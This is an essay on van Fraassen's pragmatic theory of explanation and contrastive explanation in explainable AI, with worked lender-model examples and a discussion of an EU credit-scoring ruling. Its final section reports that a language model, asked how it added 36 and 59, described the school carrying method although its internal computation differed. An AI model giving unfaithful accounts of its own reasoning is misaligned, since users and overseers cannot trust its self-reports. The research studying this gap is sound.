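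The questions that people should reject change as their background knowledge $K$ changes. *The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani, 2016) gives the example of the question of what causes gravity. Newton and his contemporaries thought that his theory left this unexplained, but as the theory succeeded, physicists gradually stopped treating the question as legitimate.

Even van Fraassen's main critics accept this account of when to reject a question, but Salmon doubts that explanations and answers to why-questions always coincide. A mourner who asks why a loved one died may want sympathy, not a cause of death. Other people want an explanation but ask "how" instead of "why". A cat dropped upside down with no spin lands on its feet, even though its angular momentum (roughly, its total spin) cannot change. Someone who asks how this is possible needs only one way it could happen that fits the known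 facts, whereas an answer to "why" has to give what actually happened.

### Grading the answers

A direct answer can still be a bad one. Van Fraassen evaluates answers by three criteria, though he is less confident in this part of the theory. The first is how probable the core $A$ is given $K$, and an answer is ruled out if $K$ implies it is false. The second is how far $A$ *favours* the topic, shifting probability towards it and away from its alternatives. The third is how the answer compares with others, which may be more probable, favour the topic more, or make $A$ irrelevant.

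The difficulty with favouring is that when a question arises, $K$ already implies that the topic is true, so the topic's probability is 1 and no answer can raise it. Van Fraassen therefore measures favouring against a reduced body of knowledge, $K(Q)$, which contains general theories and some of the facts but does not imply the topic. He admits that he can say little about how to choose $K(Q)$, and leaves the choice to context. Salmon observes that his own account of statistical explanation and Hempel's faced the same problem.

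An answer can favour the topic while making it less probable. In van Fraassen's example, there are 1,000 possibilities, $E_1$ to $E_{1000}$, and the question is why $E_1$ is the true one.

| Possibility | Probability before the answer | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| $E_1$ | 0.099 | 0.090 |
| Each of $E_2$ to $E_{10}$ | 0.099 | about 0.00091 |
| Each of $E_{11}$ to $E_{1000}$ | about 0.00001 | about 0.00091 |

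The figures in each column add up to 1. Before the answer, the first ten possibilities share 0.99 and the other 990 share 0.01. Afterwards, $E_1$ has 0.09 and the other 999 share 0.91, which gives each of them 0.91 ÷ 999, or about 0.00091. (*The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, a reprint of this part of the book, has a misprint here. It gives each alternative 10/999,000 instead of 910/999,000, so its figures add up to only 0.1.)

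At first $E_1$ was no more likely than nine of its rivals, and after the answer it is about 99 times as likely as any of them. But its probability has fallen, so anyone betting on $E_1$ against all the others together should want slightly longer odds than before. Van Fraassen offers no formula for favouring, but he says that the topic's lowest odds against any single alternative should go up and the number of alternatives at those odds should go down. In his example the lowest odds rise from 1:1 to about 99:1, but the number of alternatives at those odds also rises, from 9 to 999. His verdict that $E_1$ now stands out is plausible, but his two conditions do not settle it.

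A fact that lowers an outcome's probability does not necessarily explain that outcome. "It was sprayed with defoliant" does not answer "Why is this plant alive?", because the spraying makes the plant's survival less likely and its death more likely.

The overall probabilities can also hide a factor that matters. In an example that van Fraassen takes from Nancy Cartwright, we ask why Tom has heart disease, and the answer is that he smokes. The table shows a group of 100 people that fits her figures.

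| | Smokers with heart disease | Non-smokers with heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| People who exercise | 5 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| People who do not exercise | 20 of 20 | 25 of 40 |
| Everyone | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

In the group as a whole, smokers are no more likely to be ill than non-smokers. But smoking raises the risk both among those who exercise and among those who don't, and this doesn't show in the totals because smokers are more likely to exercise. This is a case of Simpson's paradox. To deal with it, van Fraassen adds the rule that if one of a set of relevant alternatives must be true, and an answer favours the topic whichever one is true, then the answer favours the topic.

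One answer can also make another irrelevant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a university's history department admits 20% of its applicants and its physics department 60%, with no difference between men and women. Of 100 women, 80 apply to history and 20 to physics, so the university admits 16 + 12 = 28. Of 100 men, 20 apply to history and 80 to physics, so it admits 4 + 48 = 52. Janet applied to history, and the university rejected her. "Because she is a woman" seems to favour this outcome, but once we know she applied to history, her chance of admission is 20% whether or not we also know her sex. Her choice of department therefore *screens off* her sex from the outcome, and van Fraassen counts it as the more telling answer.

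For van Fraassen, a fact that screens off an answer counts against that answer only if the fact is itself an answer of the kind requested. A screened-off answer may be incomplete rather than irrelevant, as when we say that Peter died of a blow to the head without saying how hard the blow was.

### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen claims that his theory also solves the problem of asymmetry, which the example of the flagpole and its shadow raised for Hempel. He argues that if context determines what is relevant, a change of context should sometimes reverse the direction of explanation, and he tells a story in which this seems to happen.

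In van Fraassen's version, a guest at a French country house complains that the shadow of a tower spoils the terrace at tea-time. His host, the Chevalier, says that he put up the tower in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette, and that he made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year. The length of the shadow follows from the tower's height and the position of the sun. That night a housemaid tells the guest a different story. She says the tower marks the place where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved, and that he made it tall enough for its shadow to cover, at every sunset, the terrace where he first declared his love. On her account, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower.

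Salmon objects that the Chevalier's wish for a long shadow explains the tower's height, and that this wish came before the tower. Kitcher explains why the housemaid's answer still sounds right. A full explanation would derive the height from the builder's plans and their success, which is the pattern Kitcher uses for flagpoles. By mentioning the shadow, the housemaid tells the guest something about those plans. But the original puzzle was about deriving the height from the shadow, the sun's position and the laws of optics, without mentioning anyone's plans. The story gives no context in which that derivation explains the height. Cani defends van Fraassen's account but concedes that it reinterprets the problem of asymmetry and does not solve it in its original form.

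Van Fraassen can account for ordinary cases, but his account relies heavily on $R$. A sample of sodium has a certain atomic structure and a characteristic spectrum, and according to physics anything with that spectrum has that structure. In familiar contexts, the structure counts as a reason for the spectrum, and not the reverse. Van Fraassen says this is because the questioner has asked for facts of a particular kind, such as facts about atomic structure. This describes the asymmetry correctly, but it does not explain why we ask for facts of that kind.

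### A use of science and not its aim

Van Fraassen's view of science gives him a reason to leave so much to context. As a *constructive empiricist*, he holds that science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, or right about everything we can observe. On this view, someone who accepts atomic theory believes that its observable consequences are true and commits to working with it, but may remain agnostic about whether atoms exist. But if science also aimed to explain, a theory's success in explaining would be a reason to believe its claims about things nobody can observe.

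Van Fraassen therefore calls explanatory power a pragmatic virtue, because it concerns how people use a theory and not how well the theory fits the world. Scientists give the same kind of information when they explain something as when they describe it, so he concludes that explanation is an application of science. A theory also does not have to be true to explain something. We can say that Newton's theory explains the tides and also say that it is false.

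He supports this by arguing that scientists do not give explanation priority. They require a theory to be consistent, but not to explain everything in its field. Newton published his mechanics without explaining gravity, and ignored Kepler's demand that astronomy explain why there are exactly six planets. Scientists also do not prefer explanation to agreement with observation, or insist on an explanation whenever one might be available. In quantum theory, for example, particles that have interacted remain correlated after they separate, and the theory gives no mechanism for this. Physicists took an interest in rival theories that supplied a mechanism and made different predictions, but nobody demanded a mechanism that would leave the predictions unchanged.

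A realist may object that looking for explanations has often been fruitful. For example, physicists were right to pursue the kinetic theory of gases even though thermodynamics already seemed to fit the facts. Van Fraassen answers that their work produced a theory we have more reason to think empirically adequate, so an empiricist would also have advised them to pursue it.

One can accept van Fraassen's theory of questions without accepting this view of science. Cani cites Ernest Rutherford, who explained how atoms scatter alpha particles by describing the atom's internal structure. Rutherford's explanation answered a question that made sense to physicists who expected such effects to have microscopic causes, but one can still take the answer as literally true.

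### Any truth as the answer to any question

The best-known criticism of the theory comes from Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*. They praise its treatment of context, but object that its formal definitions place no restriction on $R$. In logic, a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, and any set will do. As Kitcher presents the argument, we take any two true statements $A$ and $B$ and construct a question with

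$$X = \{B, \text{not-}B\}, \qquad R = \{\langle A, \langle B, X \rangle \rangle\}$$

Let $B$ be "this conductor is warped" and $A$ be "Paris is the capital of France". The topic, $B$, is true, and its only alternative is false. The true proposition $A$ bears $R$ to the topic and contrast class, because we defined $R$ to hold in this case and no other. Nothing in our background knowledge rules this answer out, so the question arises. Its only direct answer is that the conductor is warped because Paris is the capital of France.

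Salmon reports that he and Kitcher also proved that any truth can be an indispensable part of an explanation that gets the highest marks under van Fraassen's grading. The fact about Paris should get low marks on its own, since it does not make warping any more likely than not warping. But suppose the core of the answer is "Paris is the capital of France, and if Paris is the capital of France, this conductor is warped". This statement is true and implies the topic, so it favours the topic as much as any answer could. If we define $R$ so that nothing else is relevant, it also has no rivals. Kitcher's own theory has a similar weakness, since it struggles to exclude derivations of a fact from itself.

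Their more vivid case asks why President Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day that year, or later, with astral influence as $R$. The answer describes the positions of the stars and planets at his birth. Astronomical records make that description practically certain. An astrologer who already knows the date of death can derive it from the description, and according to astrology no other fact would matter as much. Salmon concludes that the answer rates as highly as possible on all three criteria.

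That verdict depends on whose beliefs go into $K(Q)$. If they include astrology, the positions of the planets strongly favour the date, but if they include only modern science, the positions do not change the probabilities and the answer gets a very poor mark for favouring. So the Kennedy case shows that people with bad theories will give bad explanations high marks. The Paris example is more damaging because it needs no false beliefs.

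Kitcher and Salmon pose a dilemma for van Fraassen. If he leaves $R$ unrestricted, anything can explain anything. If he restricts it, he must admit that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting the observable facts, which he set out to deny. Salmon suggests adding a fourth presupposition, that $R$ is a genuine relevance relation, but warns that this brings back all the old difficulties. Deducibility alone is not enough, as the flagpole example shows, and a requirement to cite laws needs a way to distinguish laws from accidental generalisations.

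### Whether accepted science can limit relevance

Van Fraassen's defenders reply that he had already restricted $R$. Lloyd and Anderson, following an argument by Alan Richardson, quote van Fraassen's statement that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines which factors are scientifically relevant, and the questioner's interests select among them. Astral influence is not one of these factors, so we should reject the question about Kennedy instead of grading answers to it. Cani makes the same reply about the artificial relation in the formal argument, because no accepted science contains that relation. He also accepts that, on this view, astrological explanations would be legitimate in a community whose accepted theories included astrology.

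Lloyd and Anderson illustrate the restriction with a study in which one subject developed lung cancer and the others did not. Bill asks for an explanation in terms of smoking history, and Jane answers that this subject smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick thinks that smoking has nothing to do with cancer. He can reject Bill's question if this belief follows from a scientific theory he accepts, but he cannot reject it if he only has his tarot reader's word. In that case, the most he can say is that he has no answer.

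They also point out that Kitcher and Salmon reject astral influence because twentieth-century science does not recognise it. A realist may believe that every event has a complete and correct explanation, whether or not anyone knows it, but has to consult current theories to find out what that explanation is. So in practice, realists and pragmatists would accept and reject the same questions.

This answers the Kennedy case, but it does not fit everything van Fraassen wrote. In discussing the conductor, he says that a request for the events leading up to the warping allows "even spells cast by witches" as relevant, because the evaluation of answers comes later. If a spell can count as relevant at that stage, so can the position of Jupiter. The restriction his defenders quote comes from an earlier discussion of causes, and he did not include it in his definition of a why-question. They could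 add it, but then accepted science would mostly determine which statements count as explanations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result "rather deflationary". A scientific explanation is any answer that uses current science and a relevance relation that current science approves. This gives no guidance to people who agree about the facts but disagree about whether those facts explain anything. The philosophers who argued over the breast-density classifier were in this position, since they agreed that its weights and inputs determine its outputs. XAI in general has no settled science of relevance to appeal to. The encyclopedia also gives the best reply available to van Fraassen, which is that a thin theory is no worse than its rivals if nobody can produce a more informative one that works. Kitcher's theory is more informative, but it gets the temporal direction of explanation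 wrong.

One can also accept many relevance relations without making explanation depend on context. A traveller's interests determine whether she asks which of two towns is further north or which is larger, but they do not affect the answer to either question. Similarly, an engineer's interests determine whether she asks for the event that set off the warping or for the condition that made it possible. Once she has fixed the topic, the contrast class and the relevance relation, her interests do not affect whether moisture in a switch set off the short circuit. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Hempel could agree that different people want different things explained. To threaten a theory like Hempel's, van Fraassen would have to show that interests still matter when the thing to be explained is fully specified.

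In the story of the tower, the guest asks about the shadow and gets an answer from optics, while the question about the tower's height gets an answer from the builder's intentions. These are different questions with different relevance relations, and neither answer changes with the audience, so the story does not show that explanation depends on the audience. Van Fraassen has a better case in how answers are graded. How far an answer favours its topic depends on what we include in $K(Q)$, and two people who ask exactly the same question may include different facts.

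## Contrast classes for the decisions of AI models

Van Fraassen's critics concentrated on the relevance relation, which he left almost unrestricted. The contrast class has drawn less criticism, and XAI researchers have used it more. A customer who asks a bank "Why did you decline me?" may be contrasting the refusal with any of the other things the bank could have done, and the facts that answer her question depend on which one she means.

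### A lender with three decisions

Suppose a lender's model can decline an application, approve it or refer it to a member of staff. It uses the applicant's income $i$ and debt $d$, both in units of £10,000, and the number of payments she has missed, $m$. It calculates a score for each decision and chooses the highest:

$$\text{decline} = d + m, \qquad \text{refer} = i + d - m, \qquad \text{approve} = 2i - d - 2m$$

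One applicant earns £30,000, owes £20,000 and has missed two payments, so $i = 3$, $d = 2$ and $m = 2$. Her scores are 4 for decline, 3 for refer and 0 for approve, and the model declines her.

To find out why it declined her rather than referring her, we subtract one score from the other:

$$(d + m) - (i + d - m) = 2m - i = 4 - 3 = 1$$

Debt has cancelled out. Whatever she owes adds the same amount to both scores, so it cannot explain why one beat the other. If we ask why the model declined her rather than approving her, debt stays in:

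$$(d + m) - (2i - d - 2m) = 2d + 3m - 2i = 4 + 6 - 6 = 4$$

"Because you owe £20,000" therefore answers the second question well but does not answer the first, although both concern the same decision by the same model.

Many classifiers turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The odds between two decisions then depend only on the difference between their scores.

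| | Decline | Refer | Approve | Odds of decline against refer | Odds of decline against approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt of £20,000 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 2.72 | 54.6 |
| No debt | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 2.72 | 1 |

In van Fraassen's terms, the applicant's debt favours declining her application over approving it, but not over referring it. If the contrast class contains all three decisions, her missed payments are a better answer than her debt because they count against both approval and referral.

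The two questions also lead to different advice. With one missed payment instead of two, her scores would be 3, 4 and 2, and the model would refer her. Paying off debt alone would never get her a referral, since decline would still score one point more than refer. She would be approved with no missed payments and a debt of £10,000, which would give scores of 1, 4 and 5. With no missed payments but her present debt, the scores would be 2, 5 and 4, and she would only be referred. If each £10,000 and each missed payment counts as one step, the five nearest approvals are three steps away, and all of them include a cut in debt.

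### Lipton's difference condition

The philosopher Peter Lipton gave the best-known account of what an answer to a contrastive question must contain. His *difference condition* says that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. In an example from *Making a Difference*, Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis only if Jones did not also have syphilis.

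A contrastive question, such as why the model declined the applicant rather than referring her, needs more than an explanation of why it declined her and a note that it could not do both. Lipton objects that this approach would give the same answer for every foil. It also fails when the fact and the foil could both have happened. If we ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, for example, we cannot answer that Smith's illness kept Jones well.

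David Lewis proposed that we should cite something that helped cause the fact but would not have helped cause the foil, had the foil occurred. In his example, he went to Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash had invited him. His wish to see friends does not explain the choice, because he had friends in both places and the wish would also have been a reason to go to Oxford. Lewis's test correctly rules out debt in the lender's case, since debt raises the score for referral too. But the test allows bad explanations when the fact and the foil concern different people. Smith's syphilis could never have caused paresis in Jones, so it passes as an explanation of why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, even if Jones had syphilis as well.

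Lipton admits that his model is unfinished. It does not define the "corresponding" event whose absence matters, or settle what to say when there are several differences, some with opposing effects. It also works best with two actual cases. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is only one thermometer, so there is no second case to check for a missing event.

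A model's decision on a single application resembles the thermometer case, but anyone who can run the model is in a better position than Lipton expected. He writes that we would really like to compare a case with itself under different conditions. Because we cannot observe what did not happen, we make do with a similar case, such as Jones. With a model, we can do the experiment by running it again on the same application with one missed payment and everything else unchanged. The lender's model has also already computed a score for the decision it didn't make, so we can compare the two calculations and see that debt added 2 points to each.

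Supposing that the model had referred the applicant does not tell us which change to make, because she might have missed fewer payments or earned more. Lipton thinks a well-chosen foil reduces this vagueness, because it holds fixed whatever the two cases have in common. Suppose the model refers two of her neighbours. One has the same income and debt as the applicant but has missed only one payment, and the other has the same debt and missed payments but earns £50,000. If the applicant asks "Why me and not her?", the answer is her extra missed payment when she means the first neighbour and her lower income when she means the second.

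Logicians have built similar ideas into formal definitions. *Can You Tell the Difference?* (2025) divides a contrastive explanation into what holds of both cases and what holds only of the fact. As *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) points out, a person given separate explanations of the fact and the foil has to compare them herself. *Why this and not that?* (2025), partly inspired by Lipton, applies the approach to classifiers and favours explanations that put as much as possible into the shared part. For the applicant and her first neighbour, the shared part is an income of £30,000 and a debt of £20,000, and the difference is the second missed payment.

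Lipton also gives a reason to prefer contrastive answers to a full deductive-nomological explanation. If a car is belching black smoke, a complete list of the conditions that produced the smoke will include many that the engine needs in order to run. Removing one of those would stop the smoke, but it would also stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to show the driver what to repair. A derivation of a network's output from all its weights has the same drawback as the list, because it includes whatever made the network produce this output rather than another but doesn't identify it.

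### Where each method puts the foil

A counterfactual explanation has its foil in plain view. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, present the search for one as an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{c}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(c) - T\big)^2 + \text{dist}(c, x)$$

Here $x$ is the original application, $c$ is an altered one, $f(c)$ is the model's output for it and $T$ is the output we want. The first term penalises any gap between $f(c)$ and $T$, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes the penalty for even a small gap outweigh the second term, which keeps $c$ close to $x$. So the program searches for the smallest change that produces $T$, and $T$ is the foil. If $T$ is "refer", the program removes one missed payment. If $T$ is "approve", it finds one of the five combinations that include a cut in debt, and which one it finds depends on how we measure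 distance.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, distinguishes contrastive questions, which ask why something was done, from counterfactual questions, which ask hypothetically about something that was not done. "With an income of £50,000 you would have had a referral" strictly answers the counterfactual question "What if I earned more?" It also helps with the contrastive question "Why did you decline me rather than refer me?" because it identifies one difference that would have been enough for a referral. It does not show whether any other difference would also have been enough, and for this applicant at least one other would have been.

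A stated foil also lets us check an answer. McDonnell, in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, imagines a system that rejects a loan applicant and gives his short employment contract as the reason. Because of biased training data, the system would have rejected him for his ethnicity anyway. McDonnell argues that once we ask why it rejected him rather than accepting him, the contract cannot be the whole answer, since a longer one would not have got him the loan. That is right, but naming the foil is not enough to reveal the bias, because acceptance was the obvious alternative from the start. We detect the bias by lengthening the contract, running the system again and seeing another rejection.

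**Feature attribution** contains two contrasts that its users may not notice. One is between inputs. LIME switches features on and off to measure what each contributes, which, as Mittelstadt and colleagues observe, leaves open "the contribution compared to what?" A word in a document is naturally compared with its absence. But a lender's model may accept only valid salaries, so we can assess a salary's effect only by comparing it with another salary, and it is unclear which to choose.

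The choice of baseline can change the result. Take the applicant's margin of decline over approve, $2d + 3m - 2i$. Suppose we compare her with someone who earns £40,000, owes £10,000 and has missed no payments. That person's margin is −6 and the applicant's is 4. Of the 10-point gap, missed payments account for 6, debt for 2 and income for 2. If we instead compare her with someone who has the same income and debt as she does but no missed payments, missed payments still account for 6 points, but debt and income account for none. Both sets of figures are correct, but a reader who doesn't know the baseline can't tell which comparison they describe.

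Baselines cause similar trouble with images, because a program cannot remove a pixel, only change its value. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that if the baseline is a grey image, grey pixels seem to have no effect. If the baseline is a blurred copy of the original, the classifier seems to respond only to fine texture, not to colour.

An example that McDonnell borrows from the philosopher Stephen Yablo suggests that a baseline should be an alternative that was really available. A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red patches, and she pecks at a scarlet one. Saying that she pecked because the patch was scarlet is misleading, since she would also have pecked at a crimson one. But the explanation is not misleading if the laboratory has only scarlet and transparent patches. A salary of zero is seldom a real alternative for a loan applicant, so it is usually a poor baseline.

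The other contrast is between outputs. If we apply an attribution method to the decline score alone, $d + m$, with zero as the baseline, it gives 2 points to debt, 2 to missed payments and none to income. This answers neither of the applicant's questions, because income matters to both and debt is irrelevant to the one about referral. For a model that scores every option, we should instead attribute the margin between two scores and say which two they are.

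A plain **saliency map**, which marks the inputs (usually the pixels of an image) to which an output is most sensitive, does not specify a foil. For the lender, we could measure how fast the logarithm of the probability of decline changes as each input rises by a small amount. The results are about 0.57 for missed payments, −0.29 for income and 0.03 for debt. Each figure sums the answers to both questions, weighted by the probability of the foil. For missed payments, the sum is 0.27 × 2 for referral plus 0.01 × 3 for approval, or about 0.57. The figure for debt is close to zero because the model gave referral a much higher probability than approval. An applicant who wanted to know why she was not approved would conclude from this map that her debt hardly mattered, even though it appears in every one of the nearest routes to approval.

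Mittelstadt and colleagues use an example from the computer scientist Tim Miller to show what is wrong with giving each feature a single measure of importance. Someone believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. If he learned that it had only two wings, he might decide it was a fly, but he would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. It is unclear whether his belief depends on the legs, on the wings or weakly on both until we name a foil, the alternative we are comparing with a bee. The creature is a bee rather than a fly because of its wings, and a bee rather than a spider because of its wings and legs together.

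### Guessing what the questioner means

Miller did much to bring contrasts into XAI. His survey of research in philosophy and psychology, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question and holds that why-questions are contrastive. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argue in *Explainable AI* that XAI researchers were designing explanations for themselves instead of for users. Of the 17 XAI papers they checked, 11 cited no experimental research on how people explain things, and only one based its method on such research.

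Miller and colleagues argue for contrastive XAI partly on grounds of relevance. In their example, Mr Jones opens a window because he is hot. That explanation is useless to someone who wants to know why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is an equally good reason to do that. It also doesn't explain why Mr Jones opened the window rather than Ms Smith, who was sitting closer to it. Following Lipton, they add that contrastive questions are often easier to answer, because one can explain a difference without knowing all the causes of the event.

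People rarely state the foil when they ask why. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he said that was where the money was. This explained why he robbed banks and not other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything. In *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) tested how listeners work out which foil a questioner has in mind. They gave 200 people in the United States 15 short stories. One group read a why-question about each story and chose what the questioner meant from three options. The other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead.

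The last of these judgements predicted the chosen foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. In one story, Frank wants cooler air, the air conditioning works well and opening the window would not help much. Readers might expect Frank to act, but once they learn that Sally opened the window, the most likely foil becomes Sally turning on the air conditioning.

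If this holds for loans as well as everyday stories, it counts against basing the foil on the model's probabilities. A saliency map gives the most weight to the most probable alternative under the model, which for the applicant was referral. She may never have heard of referrals, and presumably thinks the alternative was getting the loan.

Language models might guess foils in conversation. Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four models, none of them current. Llama-3.1-70B matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 stories and GPT-5.2 in 10. Two much smaller models matched it in 6 and 5, and choosing at random would give about 5. The models' judgements of what could have happened instead also predicted their choices of foil much less well than people's judgements predicted people's choices.

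A program can also explain a decision without guessing which alternative, or foil, the questioner has in mind. Winikoff works with BDI agents, programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. One such agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts. Two of them are that Ann, who has a coffee machine in her office, is out, and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. The answer to "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has only two parts: the agent has a card, and it prefers to use its own. If the questioner names no foil, the agent finds every valid one, which is roughly every action it could have taken instead, and gives every reason relevant to at least one of them.

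This is cautious, but it gives up some of the advantage of contrasts. If the lender's model did the same, the answer to "Why did you decline me?" would list missed payments, income and debt, which is all the information the model has about her. Asking "Rather than what?" would often be better.

### Questions to correct

Van Fraassen held that we should correct a why-question when one of its presuppositions is false, and XAI methods differ in whether they make this easy. Winikoff's account covers the simplest case, in which someone asks an agent why it did something it never did and the right reply is "I didn't".

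Suppose the applicant's first neighbour misreads her own letter and asks why the model declined her, when it had referred her. An attribution method will still break down her decline score of 3 into 2 points for debt and 1 for a missed payment, which look like reasons for a decision that was never made. A counterfactual search handles her mistake better. If she asks what would have got her a referral, the program returns her own application unchanged, because it is the closest one that produces a referral. Someone who knows how to read this result can then tell her that she has already been referred.

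A question can also go wrong when it describes the decision correctly. The applicant might ask why the model declined her rather than offering her a smaller loan. It did decline her and did not offer a smaller loan, but it has no score for smaller loans, so no fact about her income, debt or payments explains the difference. Or she might ask what it was about her address that counted against her, when the model does not use addresses. In both cases van Fraassen's third presupposition fails, because there is no reason of the kind she asked for. It would help to tell her this and, if she asked about the smaller loan, perhaps to add that the lender chose to build a model with only three decisions.

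### Contrasts between models and between datasets

That reply is about the model's design, and an applicant can't find it by considering only changes to her application. Räz argues that XAI researchers have concentrated too much on contrasts between inputs, and that contrasts between models and between datasets matter as well. Suppose the lender's previous model was the same except that its decline score was $d$. It would have given the applicant 2 for decline, 3 for refer and 0 for approve, and so referred her. The answer to "Why did the new model decline me when the old one would have referred me?" is that the lender began to count missed payments towards declining people. If the lender only retrained the model on newer loans, the answer is a difference between the two sets of loans.

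Some contrasts of this kind are about how well models perform, not about individual decisions. Räz mentions the question of why deep networks do well on new data instead of merely fitting their training data, and suggests that we also ask why they do well in some cases and not in others.

A foil can therefore hide what most needs explaining. Telling an applicant which changes would get her a loan takes the model for granted, although perhaps she ought to challenge the model itself. Räz notes that in some contexts an inscrutable model may predict no better than an interpretable one, and thinks this alone may be grounds for challenging the inscrutable model's decisions. Mittelstadt and colleagues see a further danger, because whoever gives the explanation usually chooses the contrast. A lender that would rather not defend its treatment of debt can truthfully talk about missed payments and referrals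 instead.

Räz also disagrees with Miller that all explanations are contrastive. A complete description of a simple enough model, such as the lender's three formulas, fully answers the open question "Why did this person get this prediction?" A defender of contrasts could reply that the formulas satisfy the applicant only because she can use them to work out the answer for any foil. Räz himself says that a complete account of a model's behaviour entails every particular counterfactual, but it does not follow that the applicant had a foil in mind when she asked. His view seems more natural for simple models, but it offers little help with large ones, because nobody can take in the complete account.

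His other example is asking which input produced the prediction. This isn't a why-question, but the answer may be all someone needs. If the lender tells the applicant that its record shows two missed payments, and she has never missed one, she has found the error without considering any alternative decision.

### Letting users specify relevance

*Explanation from Specification* (Naik and Turán, 2020) is one of the few XAI papers that try to implement van Fraassen's whole theory, using a version by the philosopher Giovanni Boniolo. Naik and Turán observe that XAI designers usually decide in advance to produce a decision tree or a weighted sum, and propose that designers instead first find out what kind of reason the user wants. This specification serves as the relevance relation $R$. The designer must then write a program that gives reasons of that kind or show that no efficient program can.

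In one of their examples, a network classifies molecules represented as graphs of atoms and bonds. Chemists often explain a molecule's properties by pointing to a part of its structure, so an existing method called GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the graph that carries a lot of information about the network's output. Here, $R$ is the relation of being part of the graph. In the other example, the users are legal or forensic experts who want arguments for and against a conclusion, and the program translates a probability calculation into such arguments.

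Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen let any relation count as relevance. Naik and Turán do not answer this objection in general, and they joke that their approach postpones the problem. That may be good enough in chemistry, because chemists' ideas of a relevant reason have already been tested in scientific practice. Loan applicants have no comparable practice to rely on, and Naik and Turán recommend the approach only for fields such as medicine, forensics and science, where users have a rough idea of what they count as an explanation.

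They also simplify the contrast class to "why this output and not something else", though they say the general version could be added. For the lender, this loses a good deal of information. The smallest change that produces something other than a decline is one fewer missed payment, so an answer based on that change would never mention debt.

### What a person scored by a machine must be told

People in the European Union now have a legal right to some of these answers. The Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22) concerned a mobile phone company that refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit.

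The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, so that she can contest the result. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the agency to disclose its mathematical formula, the value it gave CK on each factor and a list of scores from the months before and after hers. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher count a derivation from all the weights as an explanation, but it would fail this test because CK could not follow it.

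The judgment also requires an answer to a question that contrasts two procedures, much as Räz contrasts models. If the Austrian court establishes that the agency's actual assessment differed from the score it sent to CK, the agency has to explain the difference. Claiming a trade secret does not by itself remove this duty. The agency must give the protected information to the authority or court, which then decides how much CK may see.

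The judgment says that the Austrian court could, among other things, find it sufficiently transparent to tell CK how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the case, says more vaguely that giving such information "could in particular be appropriate". Neither text requires such counterfactual explanations or guarantees that one will always be enough.

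The judgment also refers only to a different result, without specifying which. For CK this hardly matters, since the phone company could only accept or refuse her. The lender in the example has three options, and it could truthfully tell its applicant that one fewer missed payment would have changed the result. She might well take this to mean she would have got the loan, when she would only have got a referral. But the judgment requires that she be able to understand which of her personal data the model used, so an answer that left out her debt might still be inadequate.

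## When an accepted explanation misdescribes the model

The Court of Justice requires the credit agency to explain the procedure it actually applied to CK's data. She might still find an explanation of some other procedure clear, relevant and convincing. On van Fraassen's account, context determines what kind of reason she is asking for, and a false statement of that kind still counts as an answer. Kitcher and Salmon worried that, under this account, any fact could count as relevant to any other. In XAI, the more common problem is that the audience accepts an answer of the kind it requested even though the answer is false of the model.

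*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what produced the output, while *plausibility* is how convincing people find the explanation. Philosophers call the requirement that an explanation be true *factivity*. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a fluent, persuasive explanation can fail to capture the computation behind an output. There are several tests for faithfulness, but they rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

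### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In 2025 Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, adds 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. If the estimate is about 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, which is correct. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and we carry the 1. This is probably because the model learned to describe addition from text that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it.

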